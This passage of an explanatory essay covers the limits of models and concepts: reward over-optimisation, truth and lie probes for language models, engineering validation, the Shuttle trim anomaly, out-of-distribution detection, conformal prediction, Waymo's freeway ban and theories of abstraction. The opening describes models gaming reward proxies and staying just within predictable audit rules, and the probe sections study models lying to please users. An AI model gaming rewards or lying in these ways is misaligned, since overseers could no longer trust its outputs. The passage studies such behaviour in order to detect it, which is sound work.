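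Collecting fresh human judgements during training attacks the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kinds of answers that the language model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by splitting the distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Going from one round of retraining to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each round helps less than the last. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* finds that frequent audits reduce the unearned part of the proxy score, but warns that predictable rules encourage a model to stay just within them.

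### No concept, a correlate, or no settled meaning

A probe or reward model may fail on new text because the network never had the concept. In that case, the network's own answers should also be poor, and no probe should find the concept even when trained on labelled examples of the new text. Gao and colleagues' reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons fit this explanation, since they hardly did better than chance on ordinary comparisons. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that language models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance, which would mean that this explanation often applies.

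Failing to find a shared signal is only weak evidence that none exists, though. Ying and colleagues' probes seemed to show no connection between ordinary falsehoods and lies told to please a user, until the researchers trained the probes on both. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that their three models do have a transferable signal, because their probes beat chance on every new dataset. Some AUROCs were as low as 0.57, so some signal transfers, but perhaps not much.

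Alternatively, the network may have the concept while the probe has found only a correlate. Researchers can test this by constructing cases in which the concept and the correlate point to different answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for three suspected correlates. In one set, the model has to give a sum in square brackets, and the probe scores a right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that scores "[11]" as more truthful is detecting obedience instead of truth. The other sets make false answers more likely than true ones, or give the model a character who privately believes something false.

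All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that broke an instruction, passed all three. This supports the second explanation for these models, because better training examples were enough to extract the information. But the tests rule out only three correlates, and the probe may still rely on another.

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by adding directions to the model's activations as it answered factual questions. Adding most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, but adding the direction common to all kinds slightly reduced it. The common direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't use it.

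In other cases the concept has no settled meaning, and neither more data nor a better probe can help until someone decides what it should mean. Suppose a user asks a model to pretend to be dishonest, and the model says that Paris is the capital of France. Ying and colleagues count this answer as a lie, because the user expected a falsehood. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as something that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so they count the answer as honest. The two definitions agree on plain questions with no role-play, so those questions can't determine which definition a probe has learned.

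Changing the definition can turn a failure into a partial success. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the pretend-dishonest examples and tested it on ordinary statements, where its AUROC was 0.28. The other definition reverses the labels of the training examples, which would reverse the probe and give an AUROC of 0.72.

One sign of this third kind of failure is that people disagree about the label even when they know all the facts of the case. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may depend on the labellers' values, though their probe's success implies that the labels in their datasets were consistent. Bhandari and colleagues found a more ordinary example in PopQA, whose questions are about obscure people and things. The language models often replied by asking which person or thing was meant, and the automatic marking counted every such reply as wrong.

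## How the limits of a model are tested and written down

Engineers who simulate aircraft, reactors or valves record the conditions under which they have compared the simulation with measurements and how large the error was. Developers of machine-learning systems try to do something similar. In both fields the difficulty is judging how far a test under one set of conditions supports a prediction under another.

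### The validation domain

Engineering standards distinguish verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which measures how well the equations describe the real system for the intended use. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) recommends choosing the quantity of interest at the start.

A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which engineers have compared it with measurements. NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, defines it as the region spanned by all the tested points. Suppose a company tests a valve with cold water at 1 and 5 litres a second, and with hot water at 1 litre a second. Lukewarm water at 2 litres a second lies inside the region. Hot water at 5 litres a second lies outside it, although the company has tested that temperature and that flow separately.

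To make a prediction inside the region, engineers run the model again at the new point rather than drawing a line between the measurements. They assume that the model's error there resembles its error at neighbouring tested points. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail if the flow turns from smooth to turbulent between two tests. The chip wires for which inductance mattered only at middle lengths were a similar case.

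The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard V&V 20 (2009) gives a way to estimate the error at a tested point. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the difference E = S − D includes the model's own error, but also errors in the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. With standard uncertainties u_num, u_input and u_D for these three, and assuming they are independent,

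u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

and the model's own error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. If a simulation gives 82 °C, a thermometer reads 79 °C, and the uncertainties are 0.5, 1 and 1 degree, then E is 3 and u_val is 1.5. The model is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees too warm. Perfect agreement would not have shown a perfect model either, only one whose error the test was too coarse to detect.

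Repeating this at many points gives what NAFEMS calls an error surface, a map of how accurate the model is across the domain. Engineers can extend the map past the last test, but this assumes that the trend continues. King, Arsenlis and colleagues describe methods for this as less well established, particularly where the tested and intended conditions do not overlap. Their example is the ageing of materials in nuclear reactors. Because this takes decades, experimenters damage samples more quickly by other means and use models to relate that damage to the damage in a reactor.

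### The Shuttle's body flap

The Space Shuttle's first re-entry, in April 1981, was a large extrapolation. The Orbiter, the winged part that returned from space, had a hinged panel under its engines called the body flap. The flap balanced the craft in pitch, so that the control surfaces on the wings could stay near their planned positions. Engineers predicted how far the flap would have to move mainly from wind-tunnel tests, of which the programme had run more than 27,000 hours.

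At Mach 23.7 and an altitude of 73 km, the Shuttle Orbiter's flap was deflected by 15.97 degrees. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) reports that this was twice the amount thought necessary. The air was pushing the nose up harder than expected. The difference in the pitching moment coefficient, a dimensionless measure of this turning effect, was about 0.03.

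The explanation involves γ, the ratio of a gas's specific heats, which is 1.4 for air at ordinary temperatures. Behind the shock wave of a craft at Mach 24, the air is so hot that its molecules vibrate strongly and break apart, which absorbs energy that would otherwise go into their random motion. Brauckmann and colleagues calculated that γ fell to 1.3 just behind the shock and to about 1.14 near the Orbiter's surface. The lower γ made the air expand more as it flowed around the curved underside towards the tail, so its pressure dropped over the last 20 per cent of the craft. The nose rose because the air pushed up less on the tail.

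They tested this by changing the gas in the tunnel.

| Conditions | Mach number | γ near the craft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in a tunnel | 6 and 10 | 1.40 | Basis for comparison |
| Helium in a tunnel | About 20 | 1.67 | Nose-down compared with the flight |
| Carbon tetrafluoride (a heavy gas) in a tunnel | 6 | About 1.15 | Nose-up by 0.027 to 0.029 compared with air |
| Computation with air chemistry, flap at 16.3° | 24 | About 1.14 | Nose-up by 0.028 compared with the tunnel |
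| First flight | 24 | Not measured | Nose-up by about 0.03 compared with the prediction |

The helium tunnel closely matched the flight's speed and Reynolds number, but its error was in the wrong direction. Tests in the heavy gas, at a quarter of the flight's Mach number, reproduced the anomaly almost exactly. A computation at Mach 24 with γ held at 1.4 differed little from the tunnel results, so speed alone was not the cause.

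Before the flight, an advisory group had scaled the tunnel data above Mach 15 using a parameter that combines the Mach and Reynolds numbers. This was a sensible way to account for viscosity, but the parameter does not account for chemical reactions. At lower speeds, the predictions differed only slightly from the flight data, so anyone extrapolating from those errors to Mach 24 would have expected another small error.

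The engineers knew that hot air behaves differently and studied the effect in 1974, but the computer programs of the time could not handle the Orbiter's shape well enough for them to trust the results. They kept the prediction and widened the allowed error. Even so, the point at which the air's force effectively acted was up to 0.7 per cent of the craft's length, or 23 cm, from its predicted position, well outside the allowance. The flap could move to about 22.5 degrees, so it still had some travel left.

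*Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) later predicted the flap's deflection to within 10 per cent by including the chemistry. The actual deflection was already known by then, so the result supports the explanation more than it shows how well anyone could have predicted the first flight.

### Opening the envelope step by step

A flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and loads at which an aircraft may fly. Test pilots normally expand it gradually. They fly slightly beyond the last tested condition, compare the results with the prediction, and go further only if the two agree. The Orbiter could not approach Mach 24 in small steps, because its first return from orbit had to cover every speed from about Mach 25 to landing, with two people on board.

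Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how the programme's team estimated the largest likely errors, which they called "variations", from differences between wind-tunnel and flight results on earlier aircraft of similar shape. Those flight data stopped at Mach 3, so the error allowance was partly an extrapolation too. At higher speeds where chemistry was unimportant, the team usually multiplied the scatter between repeated tunnel tests by 1.5.

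Pilots then flew almost 600 simulated re-entries with 26 combinations of these errors, including the ones most likely to cause a loss of control. Planners made the first real re-entry as gentle as they could. It included no test manoeuvres beyond the turns needed to reach the runway, and the centre of gravity was at 66.7 per cent of the body length, within the design range of 65 to 67.5 per cent.

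Later flights could expand the other limits one at a time. The plan grew from 10 test flights to 17. Engineers tested whether the Orbiter could fly safely with its weight further forward by setting the wing's control surfaces to the positions that a forward weight would require, moving them a little further on successive flights. They planned to test the rudder at Mach 4 on the fifth flight and half a Mach number higher each time after that. Between flights, they put the measured values into the simulators and checked the next step.

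This procedure relies on a small change in conditions causing a small change in behaviour. That assumption can be wrong, but a small step keeps the craft close to a condition known to be safe. The body flap surprised the engineers at the highest speeds, where the programme could not take small steps.

### Distance from the training data

A learned system has training data instead of a list of wind-tunnel tests, so one check is whether a new input resembles them. Checking each measurement separately works badly when there are many. Suppose n training examples each have d independent measurements. The chance that a new example from the same source falls within the observed range on all of them is

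((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

A new example can be counted as inside the tested region if each of its measurements falls between the lowest and highest values seen in testing. With 1,000 tested examples and three independent measurements, the chance that a new example from the same source falls inside is 99.4 per cent. With 8,192 measurements, the number of activations in each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, it is about one in 13 million. Real activations are not independent, so the true chance is higher, but "inside the tested region" is clearly a less useful idea here than it is for a valve.

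Developers therefore combine the measurements into one distance. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how they vary together. For two measurements x and y with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, it is

D = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²)]

If ρ is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has an unremarkable distance of about 2, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 9. Neither 2 nor −2 is unusual alone, but the two almost never occur together.

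A developer can set an alarm at the distance that 5 per cent of held-out familiar examples exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent, provided that later familiar inputs come from the same source. It guarantees nothing about how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm will catch, or about the network's error on them. For that, the developer needs a further assumption, such as

error at new point ≤ error at nearest tested point + K × distance

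where K limits how steeply the error can change. Engineers make much the same assumption inside a validation domain. They often have a physical reason for it, whereas developers rarely know K.

The distance also depends on what the network measures. Li, Lu and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a network trained to separate cats from dogs has learned features for that task only. It may place an aeroplane among the cats because the features that would distinguish the aeroplane were not useful in training. An odd-looking dog may be far from the training data and still be easy to classify. The researchers found that larger networks and more data did not remove the problem. Similarly, a fluid solver's own solution contains no sign of the error just ahead of a strong shock.

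### Disagreement among networks

Another method is to train several networks on the same data, usually from different random starting values, and see whether they agree. If M networks predict f₁ to f_M, their average is f̄ and the true value is y, then

average of (f_i − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (f_i − f̄)²

This identity holds for any data. The last term is the networks' disagreement, so their average squared error is at least that large. If three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, the disagreement is 2.7, and their root-mean-square error is at least 1.6 whatever the true value is.

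Agreement among the networks does not guarantee that they are accurate, because the error they share, (f̄ − y)², does not affect how much they disagree. Their agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if they make largely independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they have learned from the same examples.

In recent results, comparing models would have exposed some failures but not others. At high pressure, the errors of the five learned potentials differed so much that at least two of the potentials must have disagreed by at least 4.6 electronvolts per atom. A chemist who ran both would have seen that at least one was wrong, even without knowing the right answer. But in the 2025 experiment that withheld strong cyclones from training, all the retrained networks underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength, so comparing them would have given false reassurance.

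### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns any model's single prediction into a range with a stated chance of containing the truth. Suppose a network forecasts temperatures, and its makers have 99 past forecasts not used in training. They list the sizes of the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 3 °C, they report each new forecast as plus or minus 3 °C.

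The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the old ones, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the smallest 90. In general, for n past errors and an accepted failure rate α, the width of the range is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This holds whatever distribution the errors follow, and even if the network is poor, though the range will then be wide.

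The argument does need the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all would not change the probabilities. A change in conditions breaks this. If the probability of any event differs by at most d between the old and new conditions, the chance of success is still at least 1 − α − d. With d = 0.05, the 90 per cent guarantee falls to 85 per cent. A large change may leave no guarantee, and the developer usually doesn't know d. The change to a chat format, where the truth probe needed a new threshold, is one example.

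The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 1 per cent of days set heat records, a forecaster could miss every record, cover 91 per cent of the other days, and still achieve 90 per cent overall. The calibration of a weather ensemble is an average too. If the outcome is exchangeable with the ensemble's 50 forecasts, it should exceed all of them on about one day in 51. In the October 2026 tests, record heat exceeded every forecast from WeatherNext 2 much more often than that. Those days were selected for being hot, so the misses don't prove that the ensemble was badly calibrated. But an ensemble can be well calibrated on ordinary days and still miss the records.

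Developers can calibrate a named group separately. For a 90 per cent guarantee, they need at least nine past cases from the group. With fewer, the formula points to an error beyond the end of the list, so the only valid range is infinitely wide. This result is inconvenient but correct, and it shows the lack of evidence in the output, which is unusual among these tools. Separate calibration works only if someone has thought of the group and can recognise its members.

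Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of conformal prediction in 2021 for conditions that keep changing. It widens the next predicted range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. The long-run rate of misses approaches the target without any assumption about the data. However, the method needs each outcome soon after the prediction, and it can miss many times in a row just after a sudden change.

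| Tool | What it guarantees | Under what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A chosen rate of false alarms | Later familiar inputs resemble the ones used to set the alarm |
| Disagreement | Average squared error is at least as large as the disagreement | None, but agreement guarantees nothing |
| Conformal prediction | A chosen share of outcomes within the range, on average | New cases are exchangeable with old ones |
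| Gibbs and Candès's version | A chosen share over the long run | Outcomes arrive in time to adjust the range |

### No detector works for every unfamiliar input

Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Any detector that raises an alarm on 5 per cent of familiar inputs will miss every new input if the new inputs come only from the other 95 per cent, even though the distribution of inputs has changed. A detector that raised alarms at random, at the same rate, would catch 5 per cent of them.

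Each of these inputs could have occurred before, so they are arguably not unfamiliar, but a change in proportions can still matter a great deal, for example when a hospital's network starts receiving only the kind of patient it diagnoses worst. Requiring the new inputs to be of a kind that never occurred before does not solve the problem, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the detector has to classify an input in a gap as either a familiar kind missing from the examples or something new. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that detection can be impossible to learn even when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and gave conditions under which it can be learned.

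Detectors can still be useful despite this result. A factory camera can very reliably notice a hand among metal parts because its makers know what kind of intrusion to expect. They can state that assumption and test it, but a good score on hands isn't evidence that the camera will notice smoke.

### Where a driverless car may drive

The makers of driverless cars write down an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. These can include kinds of road, places, speeds, weather and times of day. The domain is a validity regime, and regulators can make its limits part of a company's permit.

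Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In November 2026, California banned them from state freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101 on 5 November. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that similar incidents had happened repeatedly, and that a widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

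California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both the company's deployment and testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country, its second halt to freeway rides in 2026. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

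Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars kept driving on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

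The safety figure and the ban are compatible. A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone, however dangerous that was for the road workers. Rare conditions also barely affect an average. Suppose, for illustration, that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closure and that the cars crash there 1,000 times as often as usual. Their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 per cent, and the safety figure would still be nearly 82 per cent. The figure is weak evidence about closures, but it is still good evidence about ordinary driving.

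A closure is also hard to write into a domain as a limit. A map shows whether a road is a freeway, but a crew can close a lane overnight, and the car has to recognise the cones and signs when it arrives. The department's rule replaces a condition that the cars had not reliably met with one that they can check on a map. Like a design discipline such as keeping wires short, the rule is easy to enforce, but it also excludes all the freeway miles on which the cars drove well.

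A detector of unfamiliar scenes might help if the cars failed to recognise a closure. It would help less if they recognised the cones but misjudged which lane was open, since cones are common in training data. Waymo could reopen freeways to its cars in steps, as a flight-test programme would, starting with mock closures on a private track, then driving with a person at the wheel, and then allowing driverless cars on a few stretches where road crews report every closure in advance.

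### A theory to check against and a variable to watch

Engineers often have a more detailed theory than the one they are using. They can compare a lumped calculation with a solution of the heat equation, or a calculation for an ordinary gas with one for a gas whose molecules break apart. They can also use the detailed theory to work out what to monitor. For the Orbiter this was the temperature behind the shock, which determines when γ starts to fall. But someone who trains a network to recognise harmful requests has no equation for harm, and no known quantity that shows when the network will stop working.

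The contrast is weaker than it looks, because engineers can have a theory and still be unable to use it. In 1974 the chemistry of hot air was well understood, but engineers could not compute its effect on the Orbiter with confidence. They were monitoring the Mach and Reynolds numbers, which were the wrong variables for this effect. A theory may also lack the relevant variable, as classical plasticity does for the thin copper wires. When engineers allowed for errors above Mach 3 by multiplying the scatter in wind-tunnel data by 1.5, they had no more theoretical support than a developer who picks a threshold for a distance alarm.

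Some learned systems can be checked against something more reliable. Chemists can run a quantum calculation on a few of the atomic arrangements where they doubt a learned potential. Weather forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. Programmers can run a language model's code, and mathematicians can pass its proofs to a proof checker, which checks each step. A person still has to read the theorem, because the checker will accept a correct proof of a statement the mathematician didn't mean.

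## Philosophical and formal accounts of where concepts hold

Engineers can measure how far a concept has worked, but measurements alone do not explain why it stops working there or what it should mean beyond that point. Mark Wilson, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, approaches these questions through the history of mechanics. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, uses probability theory. Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studies what happens to a goal when a better model replaces the one used to define it.

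### Two kinds of force in one steel bar

In *Imitation of Rigor* (2022), Mark Wilson uses the example of a steel beam. At everyday scales, the beam stretches in proportion to the load. At much smaller scales, it contains dislocations, and the steel can become brittle if they move. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of everything in the beam at every scale, so engineers use a simple submodel for each scale and turn to the smaller-scale submodels only when the larger-scale ones fail. Wilson's main claim is that "force" and "cause" have slightly different meanings in each submodel, and that people move from one meaning to another without noticing.

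Ryckman (2018), reviewing Wilson's 2017 book *Physics Avoidance*, explains how this happens with "force". Gravity pulls on every point of a beam, but a stress acts across a surface. An example is a small cube of steel halfway up a 10-metre steel bar hanging from a ceiling.

| | 1 cm cube | 1 mm cube |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the cube | 0.077 N | 0.000077 N |
| Weight divided by volume | 77,000 N/m³ | 77,000 N/m³ |
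| Pull of the steel below on the cube's lower face | 38.5 N | 0.385 N |
| Pull divided by volume | 38 million N/m³ | 385 million N/m³ |
| Pull divided by area | 385,000 N/m² | 385,000 N/m² |

A cube's weight divided by its volume is the same however small the cube, so "the force of gravity at a point" makes sense. But the pull of the steel below, divided by the volume, grows without limit as the cube shrinks. That pull has to be divided by area instead, and it also depends on the direction of the surface, since a vertical cut through the hanging bar transmits no force. According to Ryckman, the mathematics for combining the two kinds of force was not available until the late nineteenth century. Attempts to explain the beam by treating even its smallest pieces as rigid had failed.

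Wilson's earlier book, *Wandering Significance* (2006), argues that many ordinary-looking words work like this. *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* (Brandom 2007) summarises his example of hardness. Engineers test hardness by squeezing rubber, scratching ceramics and striking metals, because different tests suit different materials. For a material in between, two tests can disagree about which of two samples is harder, and there may be no further fact to settle it. Wilson calls such a concept a patchwork of local uses that meet at their edges. "Weight" can similarly mean an object's mass or the pull of gravity on it, but neither meaning explains why we call astronauts weightless, since gravity in a low orbit is still almost 90 per cent as strong as on the ground.

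Wilson thinks patchworks are useful because each patch lets people reason with only a few quantities. He opposes "Theory T thinking", his name for the view that a mature science is a single set of axioms that fixes the meaning of all its terms. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Formalism* (Wilson, 2006), he points out that hard cases in mechanics, such as colliding billiard balls, often force people to abandon the standard treatment for a conceptually different one. Sometimes a series of such changes leads back to a treatment they had already abandoned.

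### What the axioms are still good for

The physicist Heinrich Hertz tried to clear up the confusion about "force" by giving mechanics a new set of axioms. Wilson thinks he failed, and argues that mechanics advanced by mapping the boundaries between different uses of the word and finding safe ways to cross them. In a review of Wilson's *Imitation of Rigor*, Katherine Brading agrees that the boundaries matter but defends axioms as a tool, because writing them down reveals which assumptions a theory already contains and which its users add from experience. She also complains that Wilson too often uses metaphor where she wants a literal explanation.

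The loop with two voltmeters supports both accounts. All the definitions of "the voltage between two points" give the same number while the magnetic flux is steady, but they can differ by up to a volt when it changes. An engineer who still treats them as one quantity is using the concept outside its limits without noticing, much as Whitehouse did with "delay". People who accept every meter reading still argue about what "voltage" means, as we would expect if earlier use of the word had never settled this case. But engineers know when the definitions stop agreeing, because they derived the voltage law from Maxwell's equations, which are about the closest thing engineering has to axioms.

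Wilson's account is less helpful for Explorer 1. Everyone agreed on what "rigid" meant, but the engineers left out the energy that the antennas would lose, and a clearer definition would not have revealed this loss.

Brandom raises a more serious doubt for anyone interested in concepts such as harm or honesty. Almost all of Wilson's examples come from physics and engineering, so patchworks may be peculiar to those subjects. Or perhaps any concept becomes a patchwork when people demand more precision than it was made for. Brandom suspects that legal concepts such as contract and property are patchworks too, because generations of judges have stretched them to fit new cases and recorded their reasons, but he does not work through a legal example. The definitions of a lie that agree on plain questions but conflict over role-play are a small piece of evidence that patchworks also occur outside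 physics.

Brandom and Ryckman also question Wilson's realism. Wilson explains the success of the patches by saying that together they cover an underlying quantum world. Brandom asks why we should be confident that there is one way the world really is if people can describe it only through patches. Ryckman has similar doubts but thinks the answer may not matter, because it makes little difference to someone testing whether a particular patch works.

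### Information that survives at a distance

Wentworth's theory starts from the effects that a detail can have. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* takes the example of typing "4+3" into a computer. The exact voltages in the chip's arithmetic unit make no difference to anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers that go in and come out. An abstraction keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops everything else:

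P(far | near) = P(far | summary of near)

Here "near" stands for every detail of one part of the system and "far" for everything not close to it. The equation means that someone with only the summary can predict the distant parts as well as someone with every detail. For planning, the summary must also be enough to predict how changing something nearby would affect the distant parts.

Far from a body, its gravity depends almost entirely on its total mass and very little on its shape, so astronomers can treat a distant star as a single point. Suppose a body consists of two equal masses, each one unit from its centre. Along the line through both masses, treating the body as a point understates its gravity by about 3 per cent at 10 units from the centre, but by only 0.03 per cent at 100.

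Wentworth's *Examples of Causal Abstraction* lists the layers that electrical engineers use: fields, lumped circuits, high and low voltages, logic gates, arithmetic and software. It describes deriving the Navier–Stokes equations from molecules as particularly difficult, because molecules keep moving and so the ones that count as "near" keep changing.

A reader's comment on Wentworth's definition raises the problem of row hammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The charges in a single memory cell are normally a detail that fades within microns, but here they can change what appears on the screen.

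### When two people's concepts must match

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between them with different unobserved quantities (latent variables). Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

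Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Λ is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas. A thermometer in either region gives the same temperature, and once we know it, learning the positions of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about those in the other.

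If Alice's latent is natural, any latent that Bob uses to explain the same connection must determine it. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Bob's value therefore determines Alice's.

No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent can be worked out from whichever he chooses only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

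An exact natural latent therefore exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. This is demanding, so the paper also allows approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. Its worked example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The more common result in one batch can nearly always be predicted from the other batch, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

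### Two circuit blocks, with and without radiation

Here is an invented example, which is not in Wentworth and Lorell's paper. Two circuit blocks are joined by a pair of wires. The left block contains two random voltage sources, a₁ and a₂, in series with a 1-ohm resistor. The right block has sources b₁ and b₂ and an identical resistor. All four sources vary independently. If V is the voltage between the wires and I the current from left to right, then in volts and amps

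a₁ + a₂ = V + I

b₁ + b₂ = V − I

V and I together are an exact natural latent. They satisfy redundancy because anyone who measures everything in either block can determine both. They satisfy mediation because knowing V and I fixes both sums, and the way the left total divides between a₁ and a₂ carries no information about the right block. V alone would not be enough, because the blocks also share a current. Adding a₁ would break redundancy, because measurements of the right block don't determine it.

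V and I are redundant here because the usual lumped-circuit assumptions about charge and flux ensure that both blocks have the same current and voltage at their terminals. Mediation needs the further assumption that nothing else passes between the blocks.

Now suppose the left block radiates and so adds k times a₁ to the source b₁ without using the wires. The table is for the case where the four sources originally had normal distributions of equal width.

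| Strength of the radiation, k | Correlation between a₁ and b₁ once V and I are known | Error in mediation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00002 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.13 bits |

Any radiation rules out an exact natural latent, because the voltage V and current I leave out the radiated influence, and a₁ cannot be added because the right block's own noise partly hides it. But the approximation worsens only gradually as radiation increases. An engineer can use the theory to measure the leak, but still has to decide how large a leak is acceptable, as with the Biot number.

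Layzell's accidental radio shows how much k can depend on the receiver. A stray current too weak to matter in most circuits produced a usable signal across its open switch. An engineer who avoids sensitive open inputs can usually ignore a computer across the room, but Layzell's search had no such rule and kept some circuits because they picked up the computer's signal. So we cannot always decide which information fades with distance before we know what receiver a person or search process will build. Row hammer deliberately exploits the same weakness.

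### Who divides the world into parts?

Wentworth's wider claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds, including AI systems, will learn much the same concepts because the world makes some summaries more useful than others. If so, people could expect an AI system to have concepts close to their own. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) examined the theory as it stood two years before the natural-latents paper. They thought it important but found several gaps.

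The most serious problem is that the definitions depend on how someone divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant, even though the particles are the same.

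Wentworth replies that physical influences travel locally, which gives a strong reason to divide the world into regions of space and time and makes a variable that mixes distant regions a poor choice. The critics are not convinced, because physicists consider centres of mass and separations reasonable variables. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X₁ and X₂, so it does not settle the matter. This assumption is safe for circuit blocks, whose designers decided where the terminals go. It is much less clear what the two parts should be for a concept such as harm.

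Jenner and colleagues also object that the earlier theorems described infinite distances, while useful concepts work over limited ones. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The error bounds in the newer paper largely answer this objection. Another objection, still unanswered, is that a concept can be present in someone's information but impractical to extract, like a message in a code that nobody can break. Alice's concept may be a function of Bob's, but the theorem does not provide a way to find that function. No theorem yet shows that minds will learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue only that systems with limited capacity have good reason to learn them.

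### When "full" stops having one meaning

When a model changes, the features on which people built a goal can break down. Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a conversation with Daniel Filan. He calls extending a concept beyond that breakdown concept extrapolation.

In his formal version, a model has a set of features, a set of environments in which it applies, and a probability distribution that relates the features to one another. For an ideal gas, the features are the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n, and the relation is

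PV = nRT

where R is the gas constant. The van der Waals equation is more accurate:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a accounts for the attraction between molecules and b for the space they take up, and both differ from gas to gas. A litre of helium and a litre of carbon dioxide at the same temperature and pressure were a single environment in the old model, and are two in the new one. Armstrong links the models by a map q that forgets the additional detail. If someone defined a goal G in the old model, an acceptable version G* in the new one has to satisfy

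G*(e) = G(q(e))

for every environment e that the old model covered. Several versions may satisfy this and still disagree about environments that the old model did not cover. If more than one of them is a natural way to continue, the goal has splintered.

For example, a supplier might call a gas cylinder "full" when it holds one mole, a fixed number of molecules. At 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 1 bar in a 25-litre cylinder and 50 bar in a half-litre one. The table shows the pressures from the van der Waals equation.

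| Gas | One mole in 25 litres | One mole in half a litre |
|---|---|---|
| Helium | 1.00 bar | 52 bar |
| Nitrogen | 1.00 bar | 49 bar |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.99 bar | 40 bar |

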